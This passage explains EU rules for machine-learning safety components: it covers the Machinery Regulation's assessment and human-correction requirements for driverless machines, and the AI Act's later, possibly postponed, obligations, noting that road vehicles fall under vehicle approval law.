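The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers driverless forklifts but not approved road cars. It requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Machines with such components must stay within their defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct them at any time. It is open to interpretation whether a network that stops learning before delivery counts as evolving.

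The AI Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, but its requirements for AI in the safety components of regulated products apply later. These requirements include risk management, suitable data, record-keeping and human oversight. The original text set a date of 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under either date, manufacturers do not yet have to meet the requirements in December 2026. The requirements will not apply directly to road vehicles even then. The Commission has to take them into account when it writes new rules under vehicle approval law, so a manufacturer would have to defend the wet-road claim to a vehicle approval authority.
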